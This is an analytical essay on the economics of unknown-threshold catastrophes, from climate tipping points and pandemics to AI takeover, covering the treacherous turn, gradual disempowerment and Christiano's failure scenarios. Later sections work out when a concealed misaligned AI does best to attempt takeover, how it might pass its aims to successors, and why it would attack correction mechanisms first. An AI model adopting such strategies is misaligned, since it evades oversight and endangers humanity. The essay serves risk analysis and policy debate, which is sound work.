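| Highest level passed safely | Chance that the next 10 units trigger the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 40 | 17% |
| 60 | 25% |
| 80 | 50% |
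| 90 | 100% |

So each success shows that the stock reached so far is safe, but raises the risk of the next increase. The risk rises this steeply only because the example assumes a threshold somewhere below 100. If there were an even chance that no threshold existed, the risk of the next 10 units would rise only from 5% at the start to 9% at a stock of 90.

The two approaches lead to different policies. Suppose that each extra unit of stock brings lifetime benefits of 2, and that the catastrophe costs 100. With an unknown threshold, one more unit at stock $Q$ triggers the catastrophe with a probability of about $1/(100-Q)$. It is worth the risk if

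$$2 > \frac{100}{100-Q}, \quad\text{or}\quad Q < 50.$$

A society that starts at 30 should therefore climb to 50 and stop. A society that has already reached 60 should stay there, because going further is too risky and going back would give up benefits without making anyone safer. Tsur and Zemel found this in 1994. Two societies with the same values and the same original beliefs can be right to settle at different levels, because one took more risks in the past without crossing the threshold.

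In a hazard-rate model, going back to a lower stock does make people safer if the hazard rises with the stock. In *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*, de Zeeuw and Zemel (2012) analyse pollution that may suddenly become more harmful. They find that people should emit less from the outset if more pollution makes the change more likely. If the link is strong enough, people should emit even less than they would after the change, because cutting emissions also helps prevent it.

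But a hazard that people cannot influence may lead to the opposite policy. If the catastrophe would destroy everything of value, a constant hazard works like a higher discount rate. With a discount rate of 3% and a hazard of 2% a year, a benefit 50 years away is worth 8% of its face value today, compared with 22% without the hazard. People who may not survive to enjoy a clean environment have less reason to pay for one, so they emit more.

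A single danger can carry both a hazard that recurs each year and a hazard from going further than before. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies Bostrom's distinction between state and step risks to AI development. A pause stops the danger of advancing to more capable systems but not the danger of using current ones, so it helps only if people use the time to make the systems safer.

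### How a possible tipping point changes a carbon tax

Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, added an unknown threshold to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. They assumed that the threshold was equally likely to be at any temperature between the highest already reached and 4.27°C of warming. The chance of crossing it when warming rises from $T_t$ to $T_{t+1}$ is therefore

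$$\frac{T_{t+1}-T_t}{4.27-T_t},$$

which is the same rule as in the example above. A rise of 0.1°C carries a 3% risk at 1°C of warming and an 8% risk at 3°C.

They considered two kinds of tipping point. One raises climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 3°C to as much as 6°C. The other weakens the land and ocean sinks that remove carbon dioxide from the air, by up to 75%.

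| | Optimal tax in 2015, per tonne of CO₂ | Peak warming |
|---|---|---|
| No tipping point | about $10 | 3.3°C |
| Climate sensitivity rises to 6°C | $13.50 | 2.8°C |
| Carbon sinks weaken by 75% | $14 | 3.0°C |

The peak temperatures are for a world that never crosses the threshold. Most of the increase in the tax comes from the effect of emissions on the chance of tipping, rather than from the need to prepare for the world after tipping. The published version, *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014), reports that the effect on the tax grows over time and that peak warming falls by up to 0.5°C.

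The dollar figures are old, but the proportions are still useful. A possible tipping point raises the initial tax by up to about 40%, yet the best policy still leaves a large risk. By the formula, lowering peak warming from 3.3 to 2.8°C reduces the chance of ever crossing the threshold from about 73% to 58%. The result also depends on a guess about where the threshold might be. If its upper limit were 3°C instead of 4.27°C, the tax could reach $16.50, and if it were 9°C, the tipping point would make much less difference.

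Lemoine and Traeger also tested what happens if temperature responds to carbon dioxide without delay. The planner then holds warming at the highest level proved safe for most of a century, as Tsur and Zemel's result would suggest. In the full model, temperature keeps rising for some time after emissions fall, so the planner cannot stop warming exactly at that level and no longer holds it constant for so long. But even in the full model, the planner discovers at once whether a new temperature is safe. If the threshold involved an ice sheet that takes thousands of years to melt, the planner would not find out so quickly.

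### Catastrophes that may already be under way

Narain and Fisher (2000), in *The Optimal Control of a Stock Pollutant with Sunk Capital*, chose a hazard rate over an unknown threshold because of the lag between a pollutant's build-up and its effects. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, think both approaches handle the lag badly. In effect, a hazard-rate model assumes that past actions have already made the catastrophe inevitable, while an unknown-threshold model assumes that they have certainly not caused one.

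In Liski and Salanié's model, passing an unknown threshold *triggers* a catastrophe, which then *occurs* after a random delay. The planner cannot see the trigger, only the catastrophe when it occurs. They compare this to skating on thin ice. The first crack is the trigger, and the skater may still have time to turn back before the ice gives way. Turning back cannot repair the crack, but it reduces the harm, because falling in near the shore is less dangerous.

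*Legacy* is their name for the probability that past actions have already triggered a catastrophe not yet seen. Suppose again that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and that everyone knows a stock of 30 is safe. Moving quickly from 30 to 40 triggers the catastrophe with probability $10/70$, or 14.3%. If the delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 years, a catastrophe that is on its way has a probability of $e^{-t/20}$ of staying hidden for $t$ years. By the same rule as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the legacy after $t$ quiet years is then

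$$\frac{0.143\,e^{-t/20}}{0.143\,e^{-t/20} + 0.857}.$$

Ten quiet years reduce the probability from 14.3% to about 9.2%, and 40 reduce it to 2.2%. The planner does learn, but more slowly than in the unknown-threshold approach, where the probability would drop to zero at once.

The legacy also depends on how fast the stock grew, so two societies with the same stock can face different dangers. If the stock had risen steadily from 30 to 40 over 20 years, the legacy when it reached 40 would be 9.5% instead of 14.3%, because a catastrophe triggered early in the climb would probably have occurred by then.

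### Why a higher legacy can justify more risk or less

A planner who fears that a catastrophe is on its way has two conflicting motives. One is to reduce the stock so that the catastrophe does less harm. The other is to enjoy the benefits of a high stock while they last. Liski and Salanié show that the right choice depends on which of two benchmark levels is higher:

- $Q_E$ is the level at which the planner would stop increasing the stock if certain that nothing had yet been triggered.
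- $Q_D$ is the level the planner would aim for if certain that a catastrophe was on its way.

Their model of a carbon budget is simple enough to work through with invented numbers. Each unit of emissions brings a benefit of 1. The catastrophe costs 80, plus $v$ for every unit in the stock when it occurs. With a mean delay of 20 years and a discount rate of 5%, the planner counts future losses at half their size. If nothing has been triggered, one more unit risks the whole loss, so $Q_E$ satisfies

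$$1 = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{80 + vQ_E}{100 - Q_E}.$$

If the catastrophe is certain, one more unit of emissions cannot cause it and only makes it worse, by $v/2$. The planner should emit as much as possible if $v/2$ is less than 1, and cut emissions as much as possible if it is more.

| | Stock matters little ($v = 0.5$) | Stock matters a lot ($v = 4$) |
|---|---|---|
| $Q_E$, if nothing has been triggered | 48 | 20 |
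| $Q_D$, if the catastrophe is certain | No upper limit | As low as possible |
| Effect of a higher legacy | More emissions in total | Deeper cuts at first |

The first theorem applies when $Q_E$ is below $Q_D$, as in the middle column, and the stock starts below both. The planner lets the stock rise and then stops for good. The higher the legacy when the planner stops, the higher the final stock. The planner would stop at 48 with no legacy and at about 55 with a legacy of 20%. In the carbon-budget model, a planner who starts with a high enough legacy never stops and is certain to trigger the catastrophe. Liski and Salanié call this attitude fatalism, and it is rational in the model because restraint would have a high cost and little benefit.

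The second theorem applies when $Q_D$ is below $Q_E$, as in the right-hand column. In this case, a higher legacy makes the planner temporarily more cautious. Suppose the stock is already 60. If the legacy is below 50%, the planner holds the stock there. If the legacy is above 50%, the planner cuts the stock as fast as possible to limit the damage. As quiet years pass, the legacy falls, and the planner eventually lets the stock return to 60 but no higher. The initial legacy affects the size and duration of the cut, but not the final stock.

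Liski and Salanié also apply the theorems to a pandemic in which too many infections could make the health system collapse. In one simulation, the planner prioritises the economy, and infections stabilise at a level between 50, with no legacy, and 110, if collapse is certain. In another, the planner prioritises saving lives and inherits 230 infections. The best policy is then a complete lockdown, relaxed gradually until infections return to 230.

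They suggest that such beliefs could explain why Sweden had milder Covid-19 restrictions than Finland and Norway. Swedish officials may have thought that catastrophe was already on its way, while their neighbours thought they could still prevent it. This is speculative, since nobody measured those beliefs, and it fits the theorems only partly. Under the first theorem, a planner with a low legacy stops the rise in infections sooner but never pushes infections down. Under the second, the planner does push them down, but because the legacy is high.

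### When the source of the danger chooses the delay

In Liski and Salanié's model, the delay is random and doesn't depend on what anyone does. Suppose instead that moving from 30 to 40 may have created an agent that can choose when to strike, like the AI in Bostrom's treacherous turn. The rest of this argument is inferred from their formula and isn't one of their results.

Let $s$ be the probability that the danger, if it exists, stays hidden through the quiet period. The probability that it exists is then

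$$\frac{0.143\,s}{0.143\,s + 0.857}.$$

For a random delay with a mean of 20 years, $s$ is 61% after ten years, which gives the 9.2% above. An agent that expects to succeed only later has a reason to wait, so $s$ is close to 100%. If $s$ is 95%, ten quiet years lower the probability of danger only from 14.3% to 13.7%.

| Quiet years | Random delay | Even chance of a random delay or a patient agent | Patient agent |
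|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| 10 | 9.2% | 11.8% | 14.3% |
| 20 | 5.8% | 10.2% | 14.3% |
| 40 | 2.2% | 8.6% | 14.3% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 7.7% | 14.3% |

The patient agent in the table never strikes within the period shown. In the mixed case, quiet years gradually rule out a danger with a random delay but cannot rule out a patient agent, so the probability never falls below 7.7%.

This undermines the policy in the second theorem, in which the planner cuts the stock and restores it as the legacy falls. If the danger is a patient agent, years without harm don't justify restoring the stock, and the agent may even be waiting for the planner to restore it. Cutting the stock could also be dangerous, because an agent that expects its chances to get worse has a reason to strike immediately.

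Real agents may not be able to wait indefinitely. They may fear discovery or replacement, or give themselves away by accident. Each of these makes $s$ smaller and quiet years more informative. How much a quiet period should reassure people therefore depends on how risky or difficult waiting would be for the agent, which people cannot learn from the quiet period itself.

### Moving thresholds and several decision-makers

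The threshold examples so far assume that the threshold is fixed. Suppose instead that it falls by one unit a year while the stock stays at 40. After ten years, the catastrophe will have been triggered if the threshold was originally between 40 and 50. Keeping the stock at 40 for ten years therefore carries the same one-in-six risk as raising it by 10 units under a fixed threshold. Past safety is good evidence of present safety only if the conditions that produced it still hold. If the threshold rises by one unit a year, perhaps because safety research is making progress, the stock can rise at the same rate without any risk.

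Crossing one threshold can also move others. *Economics of tipping the climate dominoes* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2016) models three climate tipping points that change one another's probability, and finds that together they nearly double today's optimal carbon tax.

The models also assume a single planner who bears all the consequences. In practice, several countries or companies may be approaching the same threshold, each gaining from its own advance while sharing the risk with the rest. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three AI companies competing to develop systems better than top human experts. They take 18 months if they race, with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and 69 months if they follow a common rule that serves their joint interests, with a 4.1% chance. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project,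 and the benefit of delay depends on an assumption about how productive safety research is, so these figures are not forecasts.

In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only part of the way. In a two-country version of Liski and Salanié's model, where the countries share a legacy, one country's commitment to stop emitting can lead the other to stop too. Whether a company or country should act first therefore depends on how the others would respond.

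According to Gan, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh's 2026 model has two competing firms advancing towards a safety threshold that rises over time. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can check that the other is holding back.

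## The argument that misaligned AI is a concealed threshold hazard

An agent that stays quiet until it can win is at the centre of the best-known argument that AI could kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make that argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that calls for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The case that such an AI would be a concealed threshold hazard has four premises:

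1. Capabilities that grow smoothly can suddenly make a takeover feasible.
2. A capable misaligned system has reason to behave well until it can win.
3. Its behaviour before that point does not predict its behaviour afterwards.
4. Nobody can undo a failure after that point.

A takeover here means that AI permanently takes control from humanity. The premises describe what a misaligned AI would do if it existed, and how likely developers are to build one is a separate dispute.

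### A smooth rise and a sudden opportunity

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI progress to a nuclear chain reaction. Whether the reaction dies out or grows depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. Adding a little uranium can raise that number smoothly from just below one to just above one, without changing how any single collision works. A reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons will probably have none left after 1,000 generations if each neutron produces 0.99 on average, but about 21 million if each produces 1.01.

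Proponents of this argument suspect that intelligence has at least one threshold of this kind. A human brain has the same main parts as a chimpanzee's and is only three or four times larger, yet only humans have been to the moon. They accept that the comparison may not apply to AI, because language and science may have made the difference for humans, and AI systems have had some knowledge of both from the start. But nobody knows what the critical change was, so nobody can say how far today's systems are from an equivalent.

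A takeover could also become feasible without any special new capability. If it takes 100 steps, and the AI must get every step right and succeeds at each with probability $r$, its chance of completing the plan is $r^{100}$.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | effectively zero |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |

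Someone who tested the AI on single steps would see its score rise from 90% to 99%, which looks like ordinary progress, but its chance of completing the 100-step plan would increase more than ten-thousandfold. If the AI can notice its mistakes and retry each failed step once, 90% reliability per step is already as good as 99% without retries.

The last column shows that if defenders make the plan ten times longer, an AI with 99.9% reliability has the same chance of success as one with 99% had before. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety at OpenAI, similarly argues in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that as AI improves, people will use it to defend themselves and to study how to control it. He also doubts that there will be a single moment of takeover, because skill at hacking and skill at designing biological weapons will probably mature at different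 times, and it is unclear whether controlling one company, or North Korea, would count as a takeover.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, separates four possible thresholds in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024). AI might become able to disempower humanity when:

- one system could do it alone;
- several could do it by coordinating;
- several could do it without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period;
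- several could do it in the same way over a long period.

Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any one AI system from ever being able to take over alone, and that they might succeed by keeping power widely spread. But they would probably need powerful AI systems to contain other powerful AI systems, and the systems doing the containing might join the ones they were meant to contain. Cutting off communication between the systems would help prevent that, but they could still act separately at the same time, for example if a war gave them all an opportunity.

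The protection that comes from having many AI systems therefore depends on how similar they are. Suppose humanity would lose control only if ten AI agents all turned on it in the same month, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. The chance that all ten do it is one in ten billion if their choices are independent, but 10% if they are copies that react to events in the same way. Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) that superintelligent rivals could also bargain with one another and divide the gains without needing to spare humans. Rival systems are a strong defence only if people can trust some of them, so developers must still establish whether a system can be trusted, as they were trying to do with the first one.

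Defenders might also fall behind if AI systems start building their own successors. Barak offers a simple calculation. Suppose one model takes eight months to train and each successor takes a fraction $c$ of the time of the one before. An endless series of models would then take

$$\frac{8}{1-c}$$

months, which is 16 months if $c$ is one half and 80 months if it is 0.9. If $c$ is 1, every model takes eight months and the series never ends. So this process has a threshold too. In 2025 Barak saw little sign that AI was approaching it, because progress depended heavily on electricity and computing hardware, which take time to build.

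On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their book's conclusion doesn't depend on such an explosion, and requires only that AI systems keep improving until they surpass people. Gradual improvement would therefore give defenders more time but wouldn't refute the argument, though Yudkowsky and Soares think a fast takeoff is fairly likely. Many readers assume that the argument needs an explosion. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of the book, treats the first two-thirds as roughly the story that Yudkowsky and others told in the 2000s, in which an AI's values warp as it rapidly improves itself.

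### The treacherous turn and the problem of waiting

In Bostrom's treacherous turn, the AI's aims stay the same and only its best way of achieving them changes. According to the Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn*, a weak AI cooperates because it gets more by working and trading with people than by using force, and because looking friendly gives its developers less reason to shut it down or modify it. Once it can take what it wants and resist being shut down, neither reason applies.

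A commenter on Barak's review imagines an AI whose estimate of its chance of taking over successfully rises by one percentage point a day, and which makes its attempt when the estimate reaches 23%. Its developers see 22 peaceful days and then an attack. They could try to provoke the attack on day 18 by tricking the AI into overestimating its chances by five points. But they would then face an 18% chance of losing everything, and the commenter could not say what experiment they should run next if the takeover failed.

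Other critics doubt that an AI could keep up the pretence. In 2016 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because lies quickly become complicated. Barak objects that the treacherous turn requires AI systems to be perfect at concealment when they are not perfect at anything else.

The arithmetic of the 100-step plan supports Barak, because concealment is also a long task. An AI that has 1,000 occasions to give itself away, and a 99.9% chance of avoiding it each time, has only a 37% chance of never slipping. A widely used system might have millions of such occasions. That is a good reason to expect people to catch some misaligned systems, especially early and clumsy ones. But catching one helps only if people recognise what they have seen and remove the aim behind it. One of Barak's co-authors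 on a paper about *scheming*, in which an AI covertly pursues misaligned aims, expects that by default developers would train away the misbehaviour they could see, and its observed rate would fall to zero while the underlying problem remained.

Waiting may also be too risky for a misaligned AI. Further training could change its aims by accident, its developers could replace it with a better model, or a rival AI could take over first. For an AI aiming at one particular outcome, a successor with different aims may be as bad as defeat.

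Suppose its chance of a successful takeover starts at zero and rises by one percentage point a month. Each month there is also a probability $h$ that retraining or replacement ends its hopes. If it waits $t$ months before trying, its overall chance of success is

$$\frac{t}{100}\,(1-h)^t,$$

which is highest when $t$ is about $1/h$.

| Monthly chance of retraining or replacement | Month in which the AI does best to act | Chance of takeover | Chance of a failed attempt |
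|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 0% |
| 2% | 50 | 18% | 18% |
| 5% | 20 | 7% | 29% |
| 10% | 10 | 3% | 31% |

(In the remaining cases, the AI loses its aims or its place before it acts.)

The numbers are invented, but the example shows why waiting matters. An AI that expects to last acts only when it is sure to win, so people get no warning, whereas one that expects to be replaced within a year acts while it is weak and usually fails. Such a failure could be a *warning shot*, a harmful but survivable incident that reveals a larger danger. Frequent replacement makes the takeover less likely and the warning more likely, at least for that one AI, though the next model might be misaligned too.

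The main reply is that a successor might share the AI's aims. If it did so in 80% of cases, an AI with a 10% monthly chance of replacement would have only a 2% monthly chance of being replaced by a model with different aims, and could wait until its chance of success was 50%. Developers often train new models much as they trained old ones, sometimes on data that the old ones produced, so an AI might also be able to pass its aims on deliberately. Barak finds this implausible because it would require a model that cared only about taking over the world and identified so closely with later models that it would give up its own opportunities for them. Even an AI that already ran a fair-sized company would have to keep hiding its aims. A weak AI might also do better to bargain openly than to wait or attack.

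The speed of takeoff matters here, even though the book's conclusion doesn't depend on it. If the AI's chance of success rose by ten percentage points a month, and it had a 5% chance of being replaced each month, its best plan would be to wait ten months, until success was certain. It would last that long 60% of the time, and no attempt would fail. A slow takeoff makes waiting riskier for the AI and a warning more likely for everyone else, though the threshold remains.

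### Whether the two situations differ in ways that matter

The fullest debate about the third premise took place in the comments under Barak's review. Yudkowsky wrote that there was a gap between a situation in which people can observe their failures and one in which "failure kills the observer". In Yudkowsky's view, even if the move from one to the other is smooth, lessons from the first must still work in the second.

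In an earlier exchange, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris agreed that the situations differ but said they might be similar in the relevant respects. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia. There are exceptions, such as an American hairdryer, which may burn out in an Australian socket because the voltage is about twice as high. Engineers can prevent this because they know that voltage matters and the hemisphere doesn't. With AI, it is an open question whether anyone knows which differences matter.

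Another commenter suggested that the AI's incentives are one such difference, because a system that could confidently take over has a reason to defect that a weaker one lacks. The book's supplement makes the same point with a story in which people consider making a co-worker called Bob dictator of their country, and test him by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows that the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour shows little about what he would do with an army. Yudkowsky later argued in *Irretrievability* that lending someone ten dollars will not reveal whether they can be trusted with a billion.

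Barak replied that there will be many Bobs. The first will do an intern's work, and later ones will manage teams, then a town, then a province. Lessons need only carry over from each model to the next, a much smaller gap than the one between today's systems and a superintelligence. For the treacherous turn to happen, every Bob before the last would have to seem perfectly helpful. Barak does not deny that AI could become so deeply embedded in infrastructure that extinction might follow if all the systems acted maliciously at once. But Barak expects failures of growing size before then, so humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all", rather than having had only one.

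Critics answered that people cannot convincingly fake a real opportunity to take over, so even a monitoring method improved after many failures gets its decisive test only when the opportunity is real. Another commenter imagined that every misaligned system above some level of capability can reliably hide its misalignment, while takeover becomes possible only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only misaligned systems below the first level, which might differ from the dangerous ones precisely because they were bad at hiding. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said that incidents in which an AI seized its developer's data centre and was then caught would provide useful practice, but expected progress to be too fast for any such incident to happen before an attempt that could succeed.

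A small step between models can still bring a large change in behaviour. In the 23% example, the step from day 22 to day 23 is no bigger than any other, but the AI's behaviour changes completely. Barak's view is more convincing if misaligned systems differ in how high a chance of success they would wait for. If some would act at 5% and others only at 60%, the reckless ones would probably act first and reveal the problem. As Barak points out, many companies will be running many copies, and any of them may misjudge its chances. If every system would wait for the same high chance, one more generation behaving well would be very little evidence that it was aligned.

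Yudkowsky claims that researchers won't learn enough from work on weaker systems, not that they will learn nothing. Some researchers dispute this, even though they agree that there will be a critical try. In a comment on Rob Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that the work would be insufficient, especially if researchers had help from AI systems of roughly human ability and had found ways to gain extra time. MacAskill puts the risk of an AI takeover between 1% and 40%, and nearer the bottom of that range than many other researchers do.

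Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, argued similarly in the comments on *Irretrievability* that each new level of capability brings some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that preparation with weaker systems can lower it substantially. With five levels and a 10% risk at each, the total chance of catastrophe is 41%. If preparation cuts the risk at each level to 2%, the total falls to 10%. Marks adds that the series has to end, with people handing over to AI systems that can manage the problem properly from then on. If a 2% risk continued for 100 levels, the chance of surviving them all would be 13%.

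Marks calls this a quantitative disagreement about how useful the preparation will be, and neither side gave a measurement that could resolve it. The book's critics mostly accept that an AI able to take over is in a new situation, but they deny that this makes earlier evidence nearly worthless. The argument from incentives alone cannot show that the evidence is nearly worthless, because it applies only to a system that already has aims worth hiding.

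### Failures that people might survive

Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* describes building the first AI that could kill everyone as the "first critical try". Yudkowsky accepts that human scientists might solve the alignment problem if they had a hundred years, but argues that the difficulty is that they cannot start again after a fatal mistake.

Carlsmith observes that a critical try is not necessarily dangerous. The first sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison, but people drink it because poison is so unlikely. Engineers also sometimes succeed at something very difficult the first time by learning enough from safer tests, as they did with the moon landing. The fourth premise therefore describes the stakes of a failure but not its probability.

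The premise also depends on what "failure" means. If it means a successful takeover, the premise is true almost by definition, because an AI in control of the world could stop people from switching it off. If it means any serious act by a misaligned AI, the premise is too strong, because an AI might copy itself to outside computers and be found within a week, or attempt a takeover and lose. In the waiting example with a 5% monthly chance of replacement, failed attempts are four times as common as successful ones. Carlsmith lists catching AI systems in the act as one way people could learn before a critical try.

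Yudkowsky replies that being able to survive some mistakes does not make the larger project survivable. France could lose many soldiers in 1940 without losing the war, but once the German army had come through the Ardennes forest and defeated France, it was too late to extend the Maginot Line of forts. Some commenters disputed this account, saying the line was meant to channel a German attack through the Low Countries, but the strategic point does not depend on the line's purpose.

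A mechanism for correcting mistakes can also fail. Viking 1, a lander that NASA sent to Mars in the 1970s, could receive new software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to protect its ageing battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. A misaligned AI would have a reason to attack the mechanism for correcting it first.

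An AI would also face a critical try, because it could not fully rehearse a takeover and its first attempt might fail for a reason it had not foreseen. One commenter on *Irretrievability* asked whether this made failure likely. Another replied that an attack in war is also a single try, and that Germany's succeeded. The second commenter also doubted that defeating one AI would lead to lasting protection against others. Without that protection, AI systems would collectively get many tries, and humanity would have to stop every one. But each failed attempt would also give people evidence and a reason to act, so the odds could change from one attempt to the next.

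### A threshold without an adversary, and the reverse

The first and fourth premises make misaligned AI a threshold hazard, because together they imply that harm stays limited until takeover becomes possible and is then enormous and permanent. The second premise makes the hazard adversarial, because an AI that behaves well to keep its developers' trust is predicting their response and changing what they see.

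The third premise can hold with or without an adversary. NASA's Mars Observer probe passed its tests on Earth and was lost in 1993, three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. If so, the tests missed the problem because they had not reproduced eleven months in space, not because anything concealed it. An AI's good behaviour could likewise break down in new conditions even if the AI had never deceived anyone. *Treacherous Turn* distinguishes a treacherous turn from a *sharp left turn*, in which an AI's abilities extend to many new areas but the training that made it safe does not.

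| | Takeover becomes possible and is permanent | No such point |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI conceals its aims** | Treacherous turn | Many small thefts, each of them hidden |
| **The AI does not conceal its aims** | Sharp left turn | Visible errors that people correct |

Showing that AI systems cannot or will not deceive their developers therefore rules out only the top row. A sharp left turn could still end in catastrophe, although honest systems would make it easier to anticipate. Researchers could ask them what they would do in conditions that no test had reproduced, and could believe the answers as far as the systems could predict their own behavior.

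Concealment without a threshold would look more like Barings. An AI that handled a company's payments might divert a little money each week to rent computers for its own purposes and falsify the accounts to hide it. The losses would grow each week, but the company could stop them whenever it found out. The danger would become a threshold hazard only if the rented computers eventually let the AI keep running after the company tried to shut it down.

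## The argument that AI risk accumulates

Some researchers think the effects of ordinary AI use could add up to permanent damage. This would not require an AI to have an aim of its own and a way to hide it, as secretly diverting payments would.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Under the *decisive hypothesis*, the danger from superintelligent AI is "abrupt large-scale events" that lead to humanity's extinction or "an unrecoverable decline in its potential". Under the *accumulative hypothesis*, the danger is "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time" that gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

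Kasirzadeh compares the hypotheses using systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. The analysis divides a catastrophe into four stages.

| Stage | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Initial disturbance | One misaligned superintelligence | Many AI systems, each causing local problems |
| Spread | Through all the systems society relies on | Through particular groups of connected systems |
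| Amplification | Each gain in resources helps the AI make the next | Problems in different areas make one another worse |
| Transition | Nothing can stop the AI | Society can no longer correct itself, and a shock brings it down |

Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have linked hacked household devices into networks that attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens constantly, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and rival American and Chinese blocs have split the world economy. Society survives each of these problems until a crisis combines them:

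1. An AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once.
2. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable.
3. Riots spread, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order.
4. Small errors in AI systems grow in the turmoil and disrupt hospitals and communications.
5. Governments fail to co-ordinate a response, regional conflicts become larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

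The fifth step matters most and has the least support. Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as Covid-19 showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would be permanent. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite researchers who consider an irrecoverable collapse possible but extremely unlikely.

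### Losing influence without a collapse

People could also lose control permanently while everything appeared to work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need people to function. Voting and boycotts also help, but this dependence may matter more. It is easy to overlook because no society has been without it.

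In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Companies pay people because they need their labour, and people's spending influences what companies make. If AI replaced workers, people would lose their main source of income and much of that influence.

Culture also depends on people, so an ideology that destroys its followers eventually has none left. An ideology that AI systems could spread among themselves would not need human followers to survive.

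States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to co-operate. Suppose a government raises £80 of every £100 from taxes on people's work, and a violent crackdown would reduce that work by a quarter. The crackdown would cost the government £20. If AI companies came to pay £90 of every £100 and taxes on people's work only £10, the same crackdown would cost it £2.50. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue, which can depend less on their citizens and buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. This is only a tendency, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

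No AI system has to scheme for any of this to happen. Even if every AI does what its operator asks, companies and countries that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that don't. Fixing one part of the problem can also make another worse. For example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but this would make citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

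Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might stay rich while losing influence, or might eventually be unable to afford land, energy or food. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that dependence on AI need not lead to disempowerment. For disempowerment to be permanent, people must also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. AI could remove some of those means by helping governments prevent protests, but anyone making the argument has to show that none would remain.

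### Christiano's two kinds of failure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow failure and a sudden one in *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay.

In Christiano's first scenario, AI becomes very good at achieving whatever people can measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade investors that their money is changing the world than to change it. At first people notice such problems and choose better measures, but eventually the system becomes too complex for them to correct. Because many people are getting richer, there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. He calls this "going out with a whimper".

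In the second, "going out with a bang", training produces some AI systems that seek influence. They perform well in training because that is a good way to gain influence, and afterwards they make themselves useful and look harmless. As society automates more, it reaches a point where it could not recover if many of these systems failed together. The systems then have a reason to stop co-operating, most likely during a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack.

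The first failure is a stock hazard, because people lose control little by little. It can still involve something close to concealment, since an AI rewarded for fewer reported crimes may learn to suppress complaints. The second is a treacherous turn by many systems at once. Its threshold depends on how much society has automated and how capable the systems are. Christiano adds that dealing promptly with small failures might prevent medium-sized ones, and so remove the clearest warning.

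### What would be accumulating

At least four things could build up (or run down) in these accounts. The table gives rough judgements of how far each has the four properties that let people learn from a stock hazard.

| What builds up | Small early harm? | Measurable? | Reacts to measurement? | Does late correction work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on AI | Yes, and the early effects are often benefits | Partly | No | Yes, while people can still manage without AI |
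| Access given to AI | Yes, unless someone abuses it | Yes, from records of accounts and permissions | A misaligned AI might hide some of it | Yes, until the AI can resist |
| Lost skills | Yes, while the AI works | Yes, by testing people without AI | No | Slowly, because training takes years |
| Eroded institutions | Yes, and often hard to notice | Poorly | Yes, if AI or officials can manipulate the figures | Uncertain |

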